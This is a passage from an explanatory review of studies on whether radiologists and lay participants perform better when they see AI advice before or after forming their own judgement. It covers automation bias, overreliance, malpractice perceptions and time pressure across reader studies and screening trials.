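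The two-step group often looked only briefly at the AI's answers, which would help explain both the similar times and the few revisions. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to reconsider their answers properly, the second step might take longer.

Radiologists in both groups rarely asked for a second opinion, doing so for about 1% of all findings. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group asked 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the two-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. But when they agreed with a flag, the one-step group asked less often than the two-step group (1% and 3%). The one-step group seems to have used the AI's answer to judge how sure they should be. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these differences may come from a few people.

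The one-step group said the AI was useful for 36% of the images, and the two-step group said so for 17% (p = 0.11). The gap was less than 10 points over the first five images but about 30 over the last five. The one-step group also rated the AI higher for making them faster (4.2 out of 7, compared with 2.5), although the measured times were similar. The two-step group had already finished its work when the AI's answers appeared, and made only 70 changes over 320 readings, so it had few occasions to find the answers useful.

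### What 19 radiologists can show

One unusual person can greatly change the average of a group of eight. If one radiologist in the two-step group had a flag acceptance rate 40 percentage points lower than she otherwise would have, the group's average would fall by 5 points, most of the 6-point difference between the groups. Having 1,320 answers from each person doesn't solve this, because each person's answers all reflect that person's habits.

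Fogliato and colleagues balanced the groups for years of experience and for previous work labelling images for AI training. But 5 of the 24 radiologists they selected did not finish, which could have left the groups unbalanced. Before analysing the data, they estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. The study was too small to detect a similar difference in accuracy.

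The results are therefore reasonable evidence that early flags influence experts, but weak evidence about accuracy and time. The participants also had no clinical history, saw only one image per dog, and knew their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. They had no time limit, so the study can't show whether a deadline would increase overreliance more in the one-step workflow.

### Prostate scans, with feedback between the workflows

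In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists used both workflows to look for cancer in prostate MRI scans. They first read 75 scans in the two-step workflow. At least 30 days later, they saw a summary of how accurate they had been before and after seeing the AI's answers, and how accurate the AI had been alone. They then read 100 scans in the one-step workflow, including 50 from the first study.

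In the two-step workflow, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They switched to its answer in 37 of these (20%), so they revised more readily than the veterinary radiologists. They were somewhat selective, switching in 29 of the 109 disagreements where the AI was right (27%) and in 8 of the 72 where it was wrong (11%). But switching every time would have given them 109 correct answers instead of 93.

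The next table compares the two workflows. The first three rows use all the scans in each study, and the last two use only the 50 scans that the studies shared.

| | Two-step | One-step, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 68% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 18% |
| Accuracy on shared scans | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Median time on shared scans | 145 seconds | 116 seconds |

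In the two-step workflow, the AI caused few of the errors behind the high overreliance rates. The radiologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI 120 times, and in 112 of those cases they had already chosen it before seeing the AI's answer. On the shared scans, they were 62.5% accurate unaided and the AI was 70% accurate. Its help made them slightly more accurate in both workflows, but they remained less accurate than the AI.

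As in Fogliato's results, the small changes in overreliance and underreliance show more agreement when the AI's answer comes first. However, Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of order. Everyone used the two-step workflow first, so by the second study they had more practice with the software and had already seen half of the scans. The feedback could also have made them more willing to follow the AI, because the AI was more accurate than they were on average. Practice could explain the time saved as well as order could. A cross-over study would separate order from practice, as long as the radiologists received feedback either before both workflows or not at all.

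### Knee scans and heart traces

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which physicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first than when they made a diagnosis first. In the first experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans in each order, they also saw a heat map of the areas that supposedly most influenced the AI's answer. In the second, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each reader worked in only one order, and the simulated AI was right on about 70% of the ECGs. After the AI's answer, the readers saw a written explanation and could then revise their diagnosis.

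In the table, each cell gives the accuracy of less experienced readers, followed by that of more experienced ones.

| | Two-step | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, AI's answer only | 84%, 85% | 81%, 85% |
| Knee scans, with heat map | 73%, 80% | 83%, 86% |
| ECGs, AI's answer only | 63%, 68% | 83%, 82% |
| ECGs, with explanation | 67%, 69% | 82%, 82% |

For the knee scans, the overall advantage of the one-step workflow was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it came entirely from the scans with heat maps. Without heat maps, the two-step workflow was at least as accurate. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that explanations can make people trust an AI too much, although this doesn't explain why the heat maps lowered accuracy only when readers had committed first. With 12 readers, none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant.

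The ECG result is much larger and harder to explain. Less experienced readers in the two-step group were 45% accurate before they saw the AI's answers. Those in the one-step group reached 83%, well above the AI's own 70%. On 20 ECGs, they averaged 16.6 correct diagnoses and the AI had 14. Even if they accepted all 14 of its correct answers, they still had to get two or three of the other six right. This is possible, but the one-step group may also have contained better readers. Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups with similar levels of expertise, but the one-step group never recorded an unaided diagnosis, so its accuracy without the AI is unknown.

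Cabitza and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's answer early helped readers understand the case, while readers who had already committed to a diagnosis stuck to it. The low revision rates among the veterinary and prostate radiologists are consistent with the second suggestion. Cabitza and colleagues still recommend having doctors commit first when a hospital introduces an AI system, and again at regular intervals, to check whether they are losing their skills or following the AI too readily.

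### What mock jurors think of each workflow

A hospital might also consider malpractice liability when choosing a workflow. *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) reports an experiment on this question. The researchers asked 282 adults to read about a patient with signs of a stroke, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The treating doctor wanted to give a drug that can worsen bleeding in the brain, so the patient first had a CT scan. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

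Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others read that she had looked at it before and after seeing the AI's result, and had reached the same conclusion both times. The researchers told everyone that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. They then asked whether this radiologist had met that duty.

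In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that she had not, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading version. The difference of about 22 points has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, reports 56.3% when the radiologist had not used AI. Reading the scan before and after the AI's flag therefore seems to remove most or all of the extra blame for overruling a correct AI.

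Both versions had the same flag, the same missed bleed and the same injury, so these participants can't have been responding to a difference in accuracy. The two-step workflow could therefore reduce a hospital's legal risk even if its radiologists found no more bleeds, or slightly fewer.

Suppose radiologists in a one-step workflow overrule the AI and miss 10 bleeds, and every case goes to a jury that behaves like these participants. The hospital would expect to lose about 7.5 cases. In a two-step workflow, its radiologists could miss 14 bleeds and it would still expect to lose only 7.4. Real cases are unlikely to follow this arithmetic, since most malpractice claims settle out of court and real jurors discuss the evidence. But the workflow with less legal risk could still harm more patients.

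In the double reading, unlike the single one, the radiologist looked twice and formed her first opinion before seeing the AI's result. It is unclear which of these differences the participants were rewarding. A third version, in which she looked twice with the AI's result visible both times, would help separate them. Carey suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that seems unlikely here because the radiologist had rejected the AI's answer.

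Fear of blame could also affect how radiologists use the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises earlier research by the same team, in which mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI than one who overruled it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with the AI, which would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests. If the two-step workflow reduces the penalty for disagreeing, radiologists may find it easier to reject both false and correct flags.

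In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off between lower liability and longer reading times, and says that how different workflows affect accuracy needs more research. The experiment also covers only cases in which the AI was right. Nobody yet knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

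Carey reports that Virtual Radiologic, a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report only after she has signed it. If they differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to her for another look. She still makes the final decision, but her colleague's review makes the disagreement harder to ignore.

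## Breast screening with AI advice before or after the radiologist's own reading

Wrong AI advice can badly mislead radiologists in breast screening, and experience only partly protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. The AI suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

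| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so experience made a clear difference only when the AI was wrong. If a hospital tested its radiologists with an AI that rarely made mistakes, it might not find out which of them could catch those mistakes.

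Overreliance was at most 80% in the least experienced group and 55% in the most experienced. The exact rates are unknown because BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion and still choose another wrong category. There was also no unaided condition to show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

The AI's error-free start may have made the radiologists trust it too much. If a radiologist initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, her best estimate of the AI's accuracy is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. But the AI was right on only 70% of the next 40 mammograms.

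On the other hand, she would soon have had a chance to correct her estimate. If the 12 errors were scattered at random among the 40 mammograms, the first would come at about the third on average. But she could only notice it by judging the image herself, and she may have been doing less of that by then. RSNA reports that reading times fell over the session, which could reflect growing trust or practice. To measure the effect of the first ten suggestions, researchers would need a second group that saw some errors among them.

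Dratsch and colleagues did not vary when the AI's suggestion appeared, but their results show how much harm wrong advice can do, and therefore how much harm a better order might prevent. None of the studies in this section varied time pressure, although the radiologists in the field studies had real workloads.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

An AI can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, the same cases with AI marks. The researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked.

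For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (about ten cancers) to 39% with AI (five or six). For the healthy cases that the AI falsely marked, however, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers did better with AI even though its marks were wrong.

One explanation is that a reader might take a low score to mean that a region is probably harmless, since the AI marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it.

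But both changes could also have occurred because the readers became less willing to say "yes". Everyone read unaided first, so a general shift between the two sessions could have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity without any influence from the AI. We can check this using the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly. If the readers had become less willing to say "yes" in all cases, they should have missed more of these cancers too, unless the correct marks made up for it.

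The changes in eye movements were much smaller than the fall in sensitivity. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a drop of about 6%. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. A 6% drop seems too small to account for losing almost half of the cancers, so the readers may also have looked at some of them and decided they were harmless.

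Marks may also slow radiologists down. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although cases with many marks are probably harder to read anyway.

A two-step workflow might prevent many of these misses, though Taib and colleagues did not test this order. If our radiologist had recorded ten of the 14 cancers before seeing the AI's result, she would have had to delete four or five of them to drop to 39%. The veterinary radiologists in the two-step group rarely made changes like that.

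### Marks at once or on request

*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers's doctoral thesis at Radboud University (2026), reports an experiment on the timing of AI marks. Nine Dutch screening radiologists each read 150 mammograms three times, with at least 18 days between sessions. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. Session order varied randomly between radiologists.

In one session, the radiologist read without AI. In another, the AI's category for the whole examination (low, intermediate or elevated suspicion) appeared as soon as she opened the examination, but she had to click a button to see the AI's marks around suspicious regions. In the remaining session, the category and the marks both appeared immediately.

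The experiment therefore varied when radiologists saw the AI's marks, but not when they saw its overall verdict. Both AI conditions were one-step workflows, because radiologists did not have to record a judgement before seeing the marks or the verdict. The two conditions were almost identical if a radiologist clicked the button straight away.

Gommers included more AI mistakes than would normally occur. The AI gave 48 of the examinations a misleading score, either too low to produce a mark when there was cancer or high enough to produce one when there was not. Her reported averages imply that 9 of these examinations were of women with cancer and 39 were of women without it.

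| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUC, 102 that the AI scored correctly | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, 48 that the AI scored wrongly | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, cancers that the AI scored too low | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Specificity, healthy cases that the AI marked | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Average time per examination | 32 seconds | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |

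Even without AI, the radiologists' AUC on the 48 misleading examinations is below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the healthy cases as more suspicious than the cancers. The images that misled the AI therefore also misled people. Gommers sorted the examinations by whether the AI's score was right, so the AI's own AUC is exactly 0 for this group and exactly 1 for the other 102. With AI, the radiologists' AUC moved significantly towards the AI's in both groups, whether the marks appeared at once or on request.

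Showing the AI's marks only after the radiologist clicked a button, rather than immediately, made no significant difference to accuracy or time. For the 9 cancers that the AI categorized as "low", sensitivity was 12% with immediate marks and 20% with the button, but this difference is probably due to chance. Nine radiologists read these cancers, so the percentages correspond to only 10 and 16 of 81 readings. The AI also had no marks to show on these cancers, and both conditions displayed the "low" category as soon as the examination opened, so the radiologists saw the same AI output either way.

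As in the NHS study, false marks had little effect on specificity, and radiologists found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. This fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant here, but the "low" category, which both AI conditions showed immediately, could plausibly explain it. If seeing that category early misleads radiologists, delaying only the marks would not prevent that.

All nine radiologists wanted to use AI, and seven preferred to see the marks only on request. Three of those seven would also have liked the category hidden until they asked for it. Gommers notes that this option still needs testing.

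AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a reader study in which radiologists saw AI advice either before or after making their own decision. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. They measured how often radiologists followed the advice without independent analysis when it came first, and how often they gave up a correct first impression for a wrong recommendation when it came second.

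These measures can't be compared directly. Suppose the AI gives a radiologist wrong advice on 100 cases, and on her own she would make the same mistake in 20 of them. If she sees the advice first and ends up with the AI's answer in 40 cases, her rate is 40%. If she sees it second, she starts with 80 correct answers. Changing 20 of those 80 to the AI's answer gives a rate of 25%, but she still finishes with 40 mistakes. A fair comparison would use the final errors in both orders.

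### Radiographers' warnings in Dutch screening

The Dutch screening programme has tested timing in ordinary practice, with warnings from people instead of software. The radiographers who take the mammograms can warn the radiologists about anything that looks suspicious. *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists* (Geertse and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of using these warnings between September 2017 and May 2019. Radiologists saw the warnings while reading only in alternate months. In the other months, staff reviewed disagreements at quality assurance sessions every six weeks and could still decide to recall a woman.

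Health Imaging reports 109,596 women, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation* reports 41 radiographers and 14 radiologists.

| | Warnings visible during reading | Warnings hidden during reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 360 of 1,372 (26.2%) | 349 of 1,140 (30.6%) |

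Showing the warnings early led to about three more false alarms per 1,000 women but did not lead to more cancers being detected. The difference in recall rates was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the difference in detection was not (p = 0.75). Geertse told Diagnostic Imaging that radiographers were sometimes too sensitive, giving relatively many warnings, and that some radiologists had complained.

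Even with this many women, the study could have missed a useful gain in detection. The 95% interval for the effect of early warnings, calculated from the rates and the numbers of cancers, runs from about one fewer cancer detected per 1,000 women to almost one more. Detecting an extra cancer for every 1,000 women would be a large benefit in a programme that detects six or seven.

Both groups had access to the same kind of warning, so this study tests presentation order more directly than most field studies. Alternating the months also kept gradual changes in staff or equipment from favouring either method. But the hidden warnings were reviewed at a meeting weeks later. In a two-step workflow, the radiologist would see them moments after her own reading, when she still remembered the images and perhaps had another hundred to read.

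Gommers estimates that a radiologist in the Dutch screening programme reads almost 270 examinations a day. Both groups probably worked under this kind of time pressure, but Geertse and colleagues did not vary it.

### Normal labels first, alerts afterwards

The German PRAIM study used an AI that gives some advice before the radiologist's judgement and some after. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes the AI's use by 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites.

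The AI sorts examinations into three groups: normal with high confidence, suspicious with high confidence, and uncertain. The radiologist initially sees a label only on the normal group. If the radiologist decides not to recall a woman whose examination the AI classed as suspicious, an alert appears and the radiologist can reconsider. The radiologist therefore sees the AI's advice before deciding on examinations labelled normal, but only after an initial decision on suspicious ones.

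The late alert is not entirely separate from the early label, however, because a missing label also carries information. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI correctly labels 600 of the healthy ones as normal. All six cancers are among the remaining 400, so an unlabelled examination is two and a half times as likely as average to show cancer. The radiologist knows this before she sees any alert, which gives her reason to look more carefully.

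She might also search less carefully because she expects the alert to catch her mistakes. She could then miss cancers that never trigger an alert because the AI's confidence is too low.

Of the 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 had AI-supported readings. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that covers PRAIM, reports a cancer detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women in this group, 17.6% higher than in the group without AI support. That implies about 5.7 per 1,000 without AI. The recall rate was lower with AI, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers simply by recalling more women.

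But the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. Gommers notes that radiologists could decide for each examination whether to use the AI. Suppose two sites screen equal numbers of women, and the AI has no effect at either. The first site detects 7 cancers per 1,000 women and uses the AI for 80% of women. The second detects 5 per 1,000 and uses it for 20%. The combined detection rate is then 22% higher with the AI (6.6 per 1,000) than without it (5.4 per 1,000). Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as the site, but not for a radiologist's unrecorded reasons for using the AI for a particular woman.

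Even if the AI caused the whole improvement, PRAIM couldn't show that the order was responsible, because radiologists read the comparison group's examinations without any labels or alerts. To test the order, researchers would need a group whose radiologists saw the same alerts as soon as they opened the examination. They could then compare the cancers found, the false alarms and the time taken between early and late alerts.

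### Triage and marks in the MASAI trial

Randomly assigning women solves the selection problem but doesn't isolate the effect of presentation order. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination, or AI-supported reading. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists based on the estimated risk of cancer, and also gave those radiologists decision support.

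*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Results published in January 2026 added interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

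Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the small reduction in interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis.

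The two groups in MASAI differed in several ways. In the AI group, many examinations had one reader instead of two, and Gommers adds that only experienced radiologists read the single-reader lists. The radiologists also had the AI's decision support, and they could have inferred how much cancer to expect from the separate lists for single and double reading. Any of these differences could explain the better results. The trial tested whether the package as a whole was safe and useful, which a screening programme needs to know before adopting it, but no group used the same package with the AI's marks shown at a different time.

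The Capital Region of Denmark uses a similar package and explicitly instructs radiologists to consider the AI's marks only after evaluating the examination themselves. Gommers reports that after the region introduced AI, detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and workload fell by 34%. Detection rose more in MASAI, by 29%, but the difference cannot be attributed to the late marks because the Danish programme also used a newer version of the AI, sent fewer examinations to a single reader and compared results before and after the change. Its radiologists could also have ignored the instruction.

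A trial comparing the two orders in real screening would have to be very large. Suppose radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they saw the AI's marks before their own reading, and a tenth fewer when they saw them after. Researchers would need about 230,000 women in each group, more than four times as many as in each group of MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reader studies need far fewer examinations because a much larger share of them show cancer, although this higher prevalence may change how people read.

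### When the AI reads first

A screening programme that uses standard double reading could replace the first radiologist with an AI and let the second see its marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues simulated this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. The first reading came from an AI for about half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists for the rest.

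The second readers always saw the first reader's marks and could accept, reject or add to them. The order never changed, so the study compares two sources of early advice. The marks looked the same whether they came from an AI or a person, and the researchers told the second readers the source in only half of the cases.

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
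| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false positives, but the final decisions were less accurate than when a radiologist read first. At a realistic prevalence of 0.6%, these results would mean recalling 208 of every 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first. Both rates are far above the 21 to 24 per 1,000 in the Dutch comparison, so the second readers recalled women much more readily than radiologists do in ordinary Dutch screening.

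Sossavi and colleagues also compared how second readers responded to AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. They describe second readers as about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI opinion as a wrong human one. More precisely, the odds of a correct final decision (the chance of it happening divided by the chance of it not happening) were about twice as high with the AI first (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Overall, second readers corrected about half of the wrong first readings (213 of 446). If they corrected exactly half of the human errors, an odds ratio of 2.14 would mean they corrected 68% of the AI's, about a third more.

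The AI's errors may have been easier to spot than a radiologist's, which would lead to more corrections even if second readers were no more sceptical of AI than of their colleagues. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on small ones and 21% of those on benign masses. Two radiologists who later reviewed the 304 false positives could see nothing abnormal in 23 of them.

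The comparison between disclosed and concealed sources provides better evidence of scepticism, because the researchers chose at random which cases to disclose. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). They had also received a summary of the AI's performance and typical failures, so they had some basis for deciding when to doubt it.

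Besides correcting false positives, second readers had to find cancers that the first reader had missed, which they did in only 20 of 52 readings. They also rejected 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI and none by another radiologist.

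## Timed puzzles with the AI's answer before or after one's own

The experiments described so far varied when reviewers saw the AI's answer, but not how much time they had. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) varied both in two experiments. Their participants were lay people solving puzzles, but the experiments directly test whether a deadline raises overreliance more when people see the AI's answer first than when they answer first.

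### Committing first without a deadline

Green and Chen (2019), in *The principles and limits of algorithm-in-the-loop decision making*, had earlier tested the two-step workflow on lay people without a deadline. Participants used an algorithm's advice to predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and in one version they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, cite this work among several studies in which people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone.

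In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) treated committing to an answer before seeing the AI's as a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Another is showing the AI's answer only on request. Committing first reduced overreliance in their experiment, but it requires effort that a person in a hurry may not make.

### The alien puzzle

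Swaroop and colleagues asked participants to play a doctor treating as many sick aliens as possible. For each alien, the screen showed a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to five medicines. A medicine was correct if the rules led to it from the alien's listed symptoms, sometimes through an intermediate symptom. Usually two medicines were correct, and the better one used more of the alien's symptoms.

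In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers are the best answer because they use four of the five symptoms. Brain fog also leads to broken bones, and broken bones with thirst and vomiting call for vitamins. Vitamins are correct but suboptimal because they use only three symptoms. The other three medicines are wrong.

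The best medicine earned 1 point, a suboptimal one half a point and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a suboptimal one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.5), or 70%. It gave an intermediate symptom as the reason for its recommendation. The first two recommendations were always the best medicine, because earlier research had found that early mistakes can make people distrust an AI.

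Swaroop and colleagues counted it as overreliance when a participant gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was wrong or suboptimal. Suboptimal answers are harder to catch than wrong ones. If the AI recommends antibiotics for this alien, the participant can check the rule for antibiotics and see that it doesn't apply. If the AI recommends vitamins, she will check the rule and see that they work, so she will reject them only if she keeps looking and finds the better treatment, tranquilizers.

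A later experiment suggests that many people stop after the check. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used the same puzzle in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* and reported the two kinds of error separately for the half of participants who overrelied least. Even they accepted 58% of the suboptimal recommendations and 22% of the wrong ones.

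In pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues in 2023, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's never switched to a flawed recommendation. Their overreliance rate was still 14%, so they must have reached the answers counted as overreliance before seeing the AI's. The rate was 48% when the AI's answer came first. The order probably made a real difference in the pilots, although each had only 15 to 20 participants and the researchers did not test the results for significance.

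### The timers

Participants in the main experiments worked with no AI, in a one-step workflow, in a two-step workflow, or in a mixture that randomly assigned one of these three to each puzzle. In the timed condition, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. It turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. In the two-step workflow, the clock reset to 20 seconds once the participant gave a first answer. A separate clock showed the time left in the shift.

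The timer for each puzzle was a recommendation that participants could ignore. The untimed condition had no visible clocks, but the shifts still ended after a fixed time.

The recommended total time per puzzle was also longer for the two-step group (80 seconds) than for the one-step group (60 seconds), which could explain part of any difference in speed under the timer. A hospital that switched to a two-step workflow might not give its radiologists a third more time.

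### Experiment 1: people kept hurrying after the timer was gone

In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked through four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. Accuracy in the table is the average score.

| | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
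| No AI | 58% | 59% | 63 | 41 | n/a | n/a |
| One-step | 74% | 72% | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Two-step | 75% | 75% | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |
| Mixture | 70% | 65% | 61 | 44 | 59% | 65% |

Swaroop and colleagues predicted that the timer would increase overreliance in the one-step workflow. Overreliance rose by 5 percentage points in both the one-step and two-step workflows, but the one-step increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The one-step workflow was faster than the two-step one with or without the timer.

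Participants who started with an untimed shift were much faster in their next untimed shift, after they had experienced the timer, and behaved similarly to when they were under pressure. This is a problem with the design because the untimed figures include many people who were still hurrying, which would hide some of the timer's effect.

This carry-over may also occur outside the experiment, where a reviewer who gets used to accepting the AI's answer quickly during a busy hour may keep doing so when the queue is short. But the shifts in the experiment lasted only five minutes, with short breaks between them, so the results can't show whether the habit would last until the next day.

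### Experiment 2: a timer throughout or not at all

In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each person to either the timed or the untimed condition for a single 20-minute shift. They analysed data from 316 participants.

| | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
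| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | n/a | n/a |
| One-step | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Two-step | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timed figures for the one-step and two-step groups are close to those in the first experiment, but the untimed figures are very different. People in the one-step workflow who never saw a timer took 76 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 seconds for those who also had timed shifts. This supports the idea that the timer affected the untimed shifts in the first experiment.

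Without a timer, the three groups with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or overreliance. With a timer, the one-step group was 14 seconds faster than the two-step group (p = 0.02) and overrelied more (59% against 44%, p = 0.04), but their accuracy was still similar. The timer raised overreliance in the one-step workflow by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008).

The hypothesis, however, is that the timer's effect is larger in one workflow than in the other. Overreliance also rose by 8 points in the two-step workflow, so the two increases differ by 10 points. The standard errors that Swaroop and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 8.5 points for this difference and a 95% interval from roughly −7 to 27. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it doesn't establish that answering before seeing the AI's answer reduces the timer's effect. Each group had about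 46 people, and an experiment would need almost six times as many to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

In the mixture, the same people solved some puzzles in each workflow. They were faster when the AI's answer came first, both with a timer (43 seconds against 66) and without one (60 against 95). It's unclear why the separate untimed groups took almost the same time as each other. Perhaps people who see the AI's answer first on every puzzle get used to taking their time checking it, whereas those in the mixture use it as a shortcut.

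Without a timer, people in the mixed group also overrelied on early advice more than the one-step group did. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, in which people seem to rely on advice more when they get it less often. They did not find this effect under the timer.

Some of the extra reliance under pressure may have been sensible. The unaided group scored 66% without a timer and 51% with one, while the AI scored 70% in both conditions, so hurried participants had more to gain from following the AI. The one-step group outscored the unaided group by 11 points without a timer and by 23 points with one. Its members accepted more flawed answers, but they would probably have made many mistakes without the AI.

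### Speed against accepted errors

We can estimate from the first experiment's timed shifts what each workflow would produce in an hour if people kept working at their average speed and 40% of the AI's recommendations were flawed.

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | 39 | 56 |
| Puzzles finished per hour | 92 | 64 |
| Puzzles with flawed advice | 37 | 26 |
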